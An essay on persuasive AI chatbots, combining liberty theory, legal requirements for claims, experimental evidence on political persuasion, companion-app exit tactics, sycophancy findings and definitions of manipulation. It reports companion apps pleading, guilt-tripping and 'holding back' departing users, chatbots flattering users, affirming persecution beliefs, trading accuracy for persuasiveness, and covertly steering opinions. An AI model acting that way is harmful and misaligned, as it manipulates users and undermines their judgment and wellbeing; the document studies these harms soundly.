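# Which harms from persuasive AI fall outside existing liberty and speech protections

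## What is persuasive AI, and what does legal protection against it require?

Persuasive AI means any AI system whose output changes what people believe, want or do, whether or not anyone designed it to. Most of the legal argument about it concerns chatbots, programs that use a large language model to converse in ordinary language. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others are companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant. The United States and European countries already have rules against deceiving customers and misusing their data, and they also strongly protect speech. It is much less clear what legal protection a person is owed when a chatbot influences them without anyone breaking those rules.

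An ordinary, invented case illustrates the difficulty. Neil is forty-six and manages stock for a building supplier. In January he starts using a chatbot to dispute a parking fine. He begins using it in the evenings too, first for recipes and later to discuss the news. By October he spends two or three hours a day on it. His views on tax and immigration have moved from one party's to the other's. He sleeps an hour less than he used to, and he has let two old friendships lapse because the chatbot is easier company at eleven at night. Every factual statement it has made is accurate. The company that runs the chatbot never set out to change his politics, and he could have closed the app on any evening.

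Perhaps nobody has wronged Neil. People switch parties after a year of reading a different newspaper, or lose sleep over video games, without expecting a court to intervene. If something did go wrong, it could be manipulation, attention capture or belief shaping. Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or exploiting a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Replies that played on Neil's loneliness whenever he tried to log off could count. Attention capture is design that keeps people using a service for longer than they would choose on reflection, and it may explain the lost sleep. Belief shaping is a lasting change in a person's opinions produced by conversation with an AI system, whether its statements are true or false. The change in Neil's views on tax fits this definition, however good the arguments were. Each of the three can occur without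 the others. For example, a chatbot can change someone's mind in ten minutes with a sound argument, and it can also keep someone up until two without changing any of their opinions.

### How conversation differs from an advertisement or a feed

A broadcast advertisement carries the same message to everyone. Viewers generally know that someone paid for it, and a rival can answer it in public. A social media feed is more personal. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) describes the recommendation algorithms behind feeds as software that determines what users see first and next, with little deliberate input from them. But a feed mostly arranges what other people have written, while a chatbot composes its text on the spot for the one person who will read it.

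Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues that chatbots move political influence out of the public sphere and into the individual's own deliberation. In Rinaldi's account, they shape opinion through sustained, adaptive and personalised dialogue, and their influence is cumulative and often hard to see. This is a legal scholar's argument about how chatbots work and does not measure how much they influence people, but it identifies features that matter to anyone drafting a rule.

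The conversation is private. Brown suggests that the user might be thought of as an audience of one, and nobody else is present to object. A regulator can watch the same advertisement as everyone else, but only Neil and the company have a record of what Neil read. The conversation also adapts to the user. When Neil doubts a claim about immigration, the next reply addresses that doubt, and his neighbour may get a quite different answer to the same question, so there is no fixed text to test for fairness.

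The persuasion is also continuous, so no single evening's conversation need contain anything worth complaining about. Many chatbots now remember past conversations, so something Neil mentioned in March about his divorce can influence a reply in August. A good friend also adapts and remembers, but isn't always available late at night and doesn't hold the same sort of conversation with a large part of the population.

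ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, up from more than 900 million in February 2026. In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 US adults that same month, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily, including 4% who did so almost constantly. Use has probably grown since. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports polling in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 24% in February, presumably because the pollsters asked different questions, so they are better evidence that use is growing than of how many people use AI.

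But Neil is not typical of these users. Only 10% of adults in the Pew survey used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and only 4% used them for companionship, though that 4% is still about ten million people. Politics is also a minor use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for information about the election.

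Users' own reports of harm are mixed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) surveyed 1,163 American users of language models in May 2026. It found that 22% said they had felt manipulated and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers. Yet 42% thought that using AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% thought it had worsened it. These figures settle little, because feeling manipulated is a poor test of manipulation. The most successful manipulation may go unnoticed, and some users who felt manipulated may simply have disliked an answer.

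### Three ideas of liberty

Whether Neil has lost any freedom depends on what freedom is. Political philosophers have three main answers, and each counts different things as harm.

Negative liberty is freedom from interference. Isaiah Berlin, who contrasted it with positive liberty in a 1958 essay, tied it to the area within which other people leave a person alone to act. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a driver who turns left and then right. No one blocks the road, so he is free, even though he makes every turn because he craves cigarettes and the detour will make him miss a train. Similarly, nobody stopped Neil from logging off, ringing a friend or reading the other side. On this view, the chatbot did not interfere with his liberty, but a statute that made it shut down at midnight would. Brown notes that freedom of speech has traditionally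 been a negative right of this kind, held against government. The view is attractive because it keeps officials from deciding what Neil ought to want.

Positive liberty is self-direction, meaning that a person is free when in control of his or her own life. By this standard the driver is unfree, and so is a gambler who wants to lose the urge to gamble but keeps gambling. If Neil resolves every morning to stop at ten and fails every night, his lost sleep counts as a loss of freedom. Berlin warned that once people divide the self into a higher, rational part and a lower one, somebody will claim to know what the higher part wants and will coerce the whole person in the name of freeing that part. The philosopher John Christman has tried to avoid this by looking only at how desires form. Whatever its content, a desire is free if it came from rational reflection on the available options and not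 from pressure, manipulation or ignorance. Whether Neil's new opinions on immigration are an injury would then depend on whether he knew of other reasonable positions and weighed them. But applying Christman's test requires someone to inspect how Neil made up his mind, and many opinions that people picked up from their parents would fail it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed the idea of freedom as non-domination, which he called "anti-power" in 1996 and gave its present name in 1997. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes him as saying that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is a slave whose kindly master hardly ever interferes. Pettit says the slave is unfree because the master could interfere tomorrow, whereas a believer in negative liberty has to say that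 the slave has a good measure of freedom. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not necessarily cruel or erratic. Some writers hold that power is controlled when effective and publicly known rules constrain it, while others hold that it is controlled when the people subject to it control it themselves. Pettit imagines Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. If she asks for the key that evening and Bob refuses, he does not dominate her, because he is following her instruction.

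The company behind Neil's chatbot can change its tone, its memory and how it argues overnight, without asking him. A follower of Pettit might already count that exposure as a harm, even if the company never takes advantage of it. If Neil chose a midnight cut-off for himself and the company could not override it, the cut-off would resemble Bob's key and would not reduce Neil's freedom.

Critics have long objected that non-domination just means being secure against interference. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master also provides security but is still a master. The remedy is to reduce the master's power or the other person's dependence on it, rather than to improve the master's character. A legislator persuaded by Pettit would therefore care more about how easily Neil could leave and take his history with him than about making chatbots gentler. More basically, the idea may not apply to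 Neil at all. A master can whip a slave, but the company can only have its software show Neil words, and he is free to stop reading. Unless altering those words counts as interfering with him, he is merely a customer of a powerful firm.

### The five questions

None of these ideas is yet a legal claim. To win anything, Neil or a regulator acting for people like him needs a rule that answers five questions:

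1. Who is bound by the duty?
2. What act does the rule forbid?
3. What injury counts?
4. How can the claimant show that the act caused the injury?
5. Who may seek a remedy, and what remedy?

The company that runs the chatbot is the obvious party to hold to a legal duty, but a different firm may have trained the underlying model, and each could blame the other. The source of the duty also matters, because constitutional rights in the United States generally bind only the government. A right that Neil could assert against a government censor may be useless to him against a business.

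It is harder to specify what the law should forbid, since nobody lied to Neil or threatened him. A rule might forbid prolonging a conversation after the user has tried to end it, or using what a lonely person has confided to make an argument more effective. It would have to be exact enough for an engineer to follow and still allow a chatbot to simply answer a tax question well. Neil might even oppose the rule, because he asked for the chatbot's answers and may want to keep getting them. Brown points out that a limit on what chatbots may say can infringe a right to seek and receive information, even though users remain free to ask anything.

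A recognised injury is a kind of harm that a court or regulator accepts as grounds for a claim. Neil's lost sleep is the most familiar of his possible injuries, because it can damage his health and a doctor can record it. The two friendships mattered a great deal to him, but it is not obvious that the law protects anyone against losing touch with friends. His change of politics is the strangest of the three, because he may think he is better informed than he was in January. If he has to judge whether the conversations injured him, he will be using opinions they helped to form.

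Proving that the chatbot changed Neil's politics requires showing what he would have thought without it. He also watched the news all year, prices were rising in his country, and he had recently divorced, any of which could have affected his views. An experiment that randomly assigns people to talk or not to talk to a chatbot can show that it changes opinions on average, but not whether it changed Neil's. The chat logs would record what he read and when he objected, but they couldn't establish what he would have thought without those conversations. A claim confined to lost sleep would be easier to prove, but it would leave out the change in his politics.

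Legal protection also depends on who can sue and what they can ask for. Neil could ask for money, though an opinion is hard to value in money. He could ask the company to delete its data about him, which might reduce its future influence on him but would not restore his lost friendships. His friends lost something too, but may have no claim of their own. A regulator could seek a fine or a design change, perhaps without having to prove what happened to any one user. But a design change would affect every user, including those who like the service as it is.

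## How much do chatbots change beliefs, attention and attachment?

A chatbot instructed to persuade can shift people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale in under ten minutes of conversation. Most of that shift fades within months, and a chatbot that works its arguments into everyday use seems to change opinions very little. Companion apps can keep a user who is about to leave for another minute or so with a plea to stay. There is less evidence about attachment, partly because researchers can assign people to use a chatbot but can't make them grow attached to it.

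### Opinions after one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well chatbots could persuade 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversation left people 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

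Most of the persuasion came from facts, or what looked like facts. A model instructed to supply plenty of evidence shifted opinions 27% more than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, which counts against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting what they know about each user. But the models in these tests had only a few survey answers to work with, whereas Neil's chatbot has months of his conversations.

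The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that worked would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Persuasion depended on how many claims a model made, whether or not they were true. A rule against false statements might therefore make such a chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

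Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people before the 2024 election between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale of preference between the two candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved further, by 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

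The effects were larger abroad. In Canada, the share of participants intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked to a chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people whose chatbot supported his main rival.

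It is less certain that conversation itself makes chatbots persuasive. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British sample was very large, so its result probably deserves more weight, at least for conversations full of factual claims.

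The best AI models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The advantage apparently came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. People who talked with the AI were also poor at spotting its errors. Their sense that it had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

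People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so some researchers have measured actions instead. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions. In the contest with human experts, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

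### How long the change lasts

One month after the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the longest follow-up so far, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their 2026 contest after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The charity appeal had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

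Vargiu and Nai say that about a third of the effect in the American voter study persisted after a month. That figure comes from a statistical model that compares each person's immediate change with the same person's change at follow-up. It indicates that people whose views shifted tended to keep part of the shift. Lin and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, between everyone who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and everyone who had talked to the pro-Trump one. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between the two groups was about a quarter of its original size and no longer statistically significant, and the study had too few people to distinguish a gap that small from chance. The groups still differed significantly in how many people intended to vote for Harris, but not in how many intended to vote for Trump.

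On this evidence, then, belief shaping has a lasting but small effect. But these follow-ups all measured what remained after one or a few conversations, and Neil has one every night. They can't show whether repetition might keep an opinion from drifting back or might bore him.

### Persuasion that the user does not notice

Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Writing assistants work less openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that was set to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own answers in a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with such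 an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen. As a result, they may never think of the argument they would have made alone.

A writing task still forces people to spend time on the chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied conditions closer to everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary version. At the end, some of those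 with the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for the single open argument. Velez and colleagues also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes in a hypothetical referendum. The open argument changed the result by 21 percentage points, while the covert campaign changed it by one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

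The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity explains only part of the result, because people who did encounter the argument also changed their views little. A passing mention in an answer about household budgets is much weaker than a debate. The same two models were highly persuasive when Velez and colleagues had them argue openly about basic income with a separate group. One belonged to the AI developer Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family, which had outperformed rival companies' models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

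This is the best evidence for a sceptic, because it suggests that the large effects in other experiments depend on people discussing one political question with a chatbot built to persuade them, which they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Covert persuasion also had a commercial drawback, since users in that group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

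A company determined to persuade people might have a larger effect. The researchers kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and they did not train the models to persuade, although such training had increased the effect in the British experiments. But they studied only one issue, chosen because few people hold firm views on it, so persuasion should have been easier than it would be on abortion or immigration.

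In all these experiments the AI had instructions to favour a side, but Neil brings up the news himself, and nobody told his chatbot to change his mind. The control group in the eight-week study also used a chatbot, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the secret instructions, not the effect of ordinary use. An experiment on Neil's situation would have to randomly assign people to a year with or without a chatbot and then compare their politics.

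### What a few points mean for a voter and an election

An average shift in opinion doesn't show how far each person moved. Suppose that 1,000 voters place themselves on a scale from 0, certain to vote for candidate A, to 100, certain to vote for candidate B. A chatbot argues for B and the average rises by three points. All 1,000 voters may have moved by three points. A voter who was at 20 is then at 23 and still votes for A, and only the few who began between 47 and 50 change sides. Or 100 voters may have moved by 30 points while the other 900 didn't move, in which case the chatbot greatly changed some people's politics.

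Answers about voting are easier to interpret. In the American experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a conversation with the chatbot that supported her, a net gain of about 21 people in every 1,000.

In a state with a million voters, the effect depends mostly on how many of them have such a conversation. If 80,000 did, matching the 8% of American adults who had asked chatbots about the 2026 election, and every chatbot argued for the same candidate as effectively as in the experiment, that candidate would gain about 1,700 votes. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the gain would be about 570. If all of those votes came from the rival, the margin would change by about 1,140 votes, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which would decide only a very close race. If half the electorate had the conversation on the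 eve of the vote, the candidate would gain over 10,000 votes and the margin could change by two points.

Both calculations assume that every chatbot favours the same side, which would require either one dominant company or a bias shared by several. They also assume that people who ask a chatbot when the polls open would be willing to hear a political argument from it. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. The sceptical reading is therefore right about most elections, given how people use chatbots now. It is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on people rarely discussing politics with chatbots, which could change.

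### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The most direct evidence on attention comes from how companion apps respond when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one of six tactics to keep the user talking, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used any of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

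The researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the replies that used one, and how long people stayed after receiving it. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

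| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of such replies | Average stay after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds |
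| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | None | 16 seconds |

Enjoyment explained none of the extra time people spent or the extra messages they sent. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say. Some of the other tactics made people angry enough to write back. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the five tactics, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person answered Jessie's pleas with reassurance.

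The hint also seems the least likely to drive customers away. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people these replies and asked whether they would stop using the app or warn others about it. Pleading and restraint put people off, but the hint, which had kept people longest in the earlier test, put them off no more than a neutral reply did. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to learn which tactics hold people against their wishes.

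Whether or not the tactics count as manipulation, their measured effect is modest. The most effective one kept people for an extra 82 seconds, which does not explain Neil's lost hour of sleep. The tactics also apply only when a user says goodbye, which happened in just 12% to 23% of conversations in the three datasets the researchers checked. The experiment told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. However, it tested only one reply on one evening. An app can use these tactics every time a user says goodbye, and nobody has yet measured the effect over several months.

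### Attachment and judgment

Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. Some users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when the company removed its erotic roleplay feature. Both findings suggest that users become attached to chatbots, but they don't show that the attachment is harmful.

A four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, with 981 participants, tested for harm more directly. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less. But the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Similarly, Neil's two lapsed friendships may be a cause of his chatbot use rather than a result of it.

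Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, may affect judgment as well as feeling. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used another AI model to sort the conversations so that they didn't have to read them, looking for ones that could leave people with false beliefs or in which people handed their moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot.

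Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In some cases, Claude assured users that their families or governments were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next.

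These figures mostly count risky conversations, including ones where the user may have ignored the advice. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users later told Claude that they regretted messages it had drafted for them. Others may have had regrets they never mentioned to Claude, so the true rates are probably higher. The researchers saw only individual conversations with one company's product.

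Users gave the riskier conversations more approval than average. Developers often train models on what people prefer, so this approval could reinforce the risky behaviour. The researchers tested a model that scores possible replies during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Some users may want to be told what to do, and a person can hand over a decision without losing any freedom. But a company that relied on satisfaction scores would be slow to notice when these conversations did cause harm.

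### Why an average cannot prove what happened to Neil

Most of this evidence comes from paid volunteers. People paid to finish a conversation may read arguments that a tired person would skip, and someone who chats for only 15 minutes has no bond with the chatbot to exploit. The experiments could therefore overstate the effects on some people and understate them on others, especially those in distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and effects on so few people would barely change a survey average.

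Even with a perfect experiment, Neil would struggle to prove that the chatbot changed his politics. Suppose that in a normal year 5 in every 100 people like him switch parties, and that 7 in 100 do among those who use a chatbot every evening. If the chatbot never stopped anyone from switching, it caused two of those seven switches. Neil is one of the seven, so without other evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused his switch is two in seven, or about 29%. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all seven would lose, even though the chatbot did cause two of them to switch.

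The chatbot would have to more than double the rate of switching before the chance that it caused a given switch passed 50%. An effect of 21 percentage points, like the one Velez and colleagues measured after an open argument, would raise the rate from 5 in 100 to 26 in 100 and the chance to 81%. But they measured that effect on an unfamiliar policy, straight after the conversation. No experiment has found an effect close to that size on party loyalty after months of ordinary use.

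Evidence about Neil himself could raise or lower the 29%. The claim would fail if he had already told a friend in December that he was leaving his party. It would look stronger if he had written down his reasons and the chatbot had made each of those points the evening before. For his lost sleep, the app's records would show when he said goodbye, what it replied and when he stopped typing. They wouldn't prove that the reply kept him up, because some people linger even after a neutral goodbye.

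Averages are more useful to a regulator. If 7 in 100 evening users changed party in a year instead of 5, there would be 20,000 extra changes among a million users, though nobody could tell which changes were the extra ones.

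## When does persuasion become manipulation?

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed someone's mind, but whether the chatbot did anything wrong depends on the method it used. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option, as a mugger does. They disagree about what manipulation is, and a legislature's choice of definition would determine which chatbots broke the law.

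Three hypothetical versions of Neil's chatbot illustrate the disagreement. The tailored chatbot argues for a tax cut using only true statements, chosen because they are the most likely to persuade Neil. He once told it that his divorce had left him frightened of debt, so it dwells on what he would save and leaves out the case against the cut. The flattering chatbot tells him that his views on immigration are unusually perceptive, whatever they are. When he says goodnight, the pleading chatbot tells him how lonely it will be and begs him to stay. We assume for now that the company planned all of this.

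### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and they are more effective when they target a particular person's weaknesses. Strictly, though, the influence only has to be deliberately hidden to count as manipulation.

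Their main example is someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans to spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing she will probably see them, and she decides not to drink. The articles are true and she already thought she shouldn't drink, but her friends have still manipulated her, because they secretly steered her to a decision she thinks is her own. If they had instead tempted her by putting fine martinis in front of her, they would not have manipulated her, even if she gave in, because she could have seen what they were doing.

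The tailored chatbot resembles the friends who post articles. Neil can read every argument, but he doesn't know that his fear of debt determined which ones he received. If the chatbot told him this and said that it was arguing for one side, it would be persuading him rather than manipulating him. The flattery is manipulation as long as Neil mistakes it for an honest opinion. The plea isn't manipulation, because he can see what the chatbot is trying to get him to do. Susser and colleagues similarly conclude that Uber's app wasn't manipulating drivers when it asked those who were logging off whether they were sure and told them that demand was high. They would worry more if the app secretly timed these messages for when a driver had bills to pay. By the same reasoning, a plea that the chatbot saved for Neil's loneliest evenings might count as manipulation.

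Many people would call a guilt trip manipulative even when it is obvious. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The daughter may see exactly what he is doing and still cancel. Susser and colleagues reply that the decision remained hers. In their view, her father coerced her if she could not resist the pressure, and if she could, she simply acted for a bad reason. This seems strained, because a guilt trip is not much like a threat, and describing her as acting for a bad reason leaves out what her father did to give her that reason.

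In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) also objects to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Under that definition, a salesman's trick is not manipulation if the customer sees through it. Whether the salesman was manipulative would then depend on how alert his customer was, and governments could try to abolish manipulation by educating its targets. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they work every time. A statute would probably have to do the same, because a regulator can examine a company's methods more easily than it can find out what each customer noticed.

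### Influence that leaves out reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's "capacity for reflection and deliberation", in a definition quoted by Susser and colleagues. The influence does not have to be hidden. His *Manipulation* begins with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. To find out whether the emotions users displayed would change, the company showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, a change that gave them nothing to deliberate about.

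On this definition, the plea and the flattery are manipulative to some degree, because they work through guilt and vanity. The tailored chatbot is less manipulative, because it gives Neil an argument to think about. Someone could still object that he can't reflect properly on a tax cut after hearing only one side.

Plenty of acceptable influence involves little reflection. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) mentions dressing up for a job interview and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which can move people without telling them anything new. Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and his definition can accommodate these cases if they leave people enough room to reflect. The answer then depends on what counts as "sufficiently", which Susser and colleagues regard as a moral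 judgment in disguise. Suppose that the police trick a kidnapper to save the victim. Susser and colleagues argue that if the trick was justified, then it apparently engaged the kidnapper's reflection sufficiently, so it wasn't manipulation. It is more natural to say that the police manipulated the kidnapper and were right to.

An engineer would also struggle to know how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, and offers an approximate one as the basis for a legal right.

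### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described norms for a healthy state of mind: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". He judged an attempt by the influencer's own standards, so on his view a person who sincerely passes on a false belief is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers judge it by whether the resulting state of mind is actually faulty.

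The flattery is the easiest case, because it gives Neil a false belief about how perceptive he is. The plea makes him feel guilty about hurting software, and if the software has no feelings, his guilt is misplaced. The tailored chatbot tells him nothing false, but it may distort his attention. Whether it does is partly a political question, because some people think voters should judge a tax by its effect on the whole country, while others think it sensible for Neil to judge it by his own debts.

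True statements can also mislead by what they suggest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by describing real, recent crashes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) warns that regulators who treat accuracy as the main test of a chatbot's output can miss this kind of influence.

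Nagging is a difficult case for Noggle's original definition. A teenager who nags for a phone need not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion, since the parent may give in to get some peace. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, and counts weakness of will as a mistake. On this account, pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgment. The account fits Neil's case well if he has resolved to stop at ten and the plea keeps him up until midnight. It fits the nagging case less well if the parent calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

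### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's definition, an influencer acts manipulatively when he chooses a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it shows that person any reasons there may be to do so. It doesn't matter whether good reasons exist. A salesman may believe that a customer needs a new car and still manipulate her by appealing to her pride, if he would have used any line that worked.

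On this view, the plea and the flattery are manipulative if the company chose them purely for their effect. Whether the tailored chatbot is manipulating Neil depends on why it uses true arguments. If it would have switched to lies as soon as lies worked better, it is manipulating him, even though everything he read was accurate. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) accepts a similar verdict on a politician imagined by the philosopher Moti Gorin. The politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win her the election.

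Accusing this politician of manipulation is odd, because her voters received arguments they could check and might reasonably say that her motives were her own business. The definition also covers parents who distract a small child instead of explaining things. Klenk replies that calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong, and that parents are often justified. This is consistent, but a statute using the definition would need a second test to distinguish the parents from the companion app. Klenk also acknowledges the risk of classifying too much generative AI as manipulative.

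The tailored chatbot is the hardest of the three for a regulator to judge. A transcript would show the plea, and often the flattery, but it wouldn't show whether Neil knew how the chatbot selected its arguments or why it chose true ones. The regulator would need the company's instructions and training records. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, people can identify the feature of an influence they object to and ask whether it is wrong, without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. So a legislature could regulate pleas made after a user says goodbye without defining the term.

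### When nobody planned the influence

A chatbot can also acquire these habits without anyone planning them. If raters comparing pairs of a model's replies choose the more flattering one 55 times out of 100, training on their preferences can make the model more flattering. The raters may not realise that they are rewarding flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training could also explain why models sound authoritative when they are wrong, since raters may prefer a confident tone.

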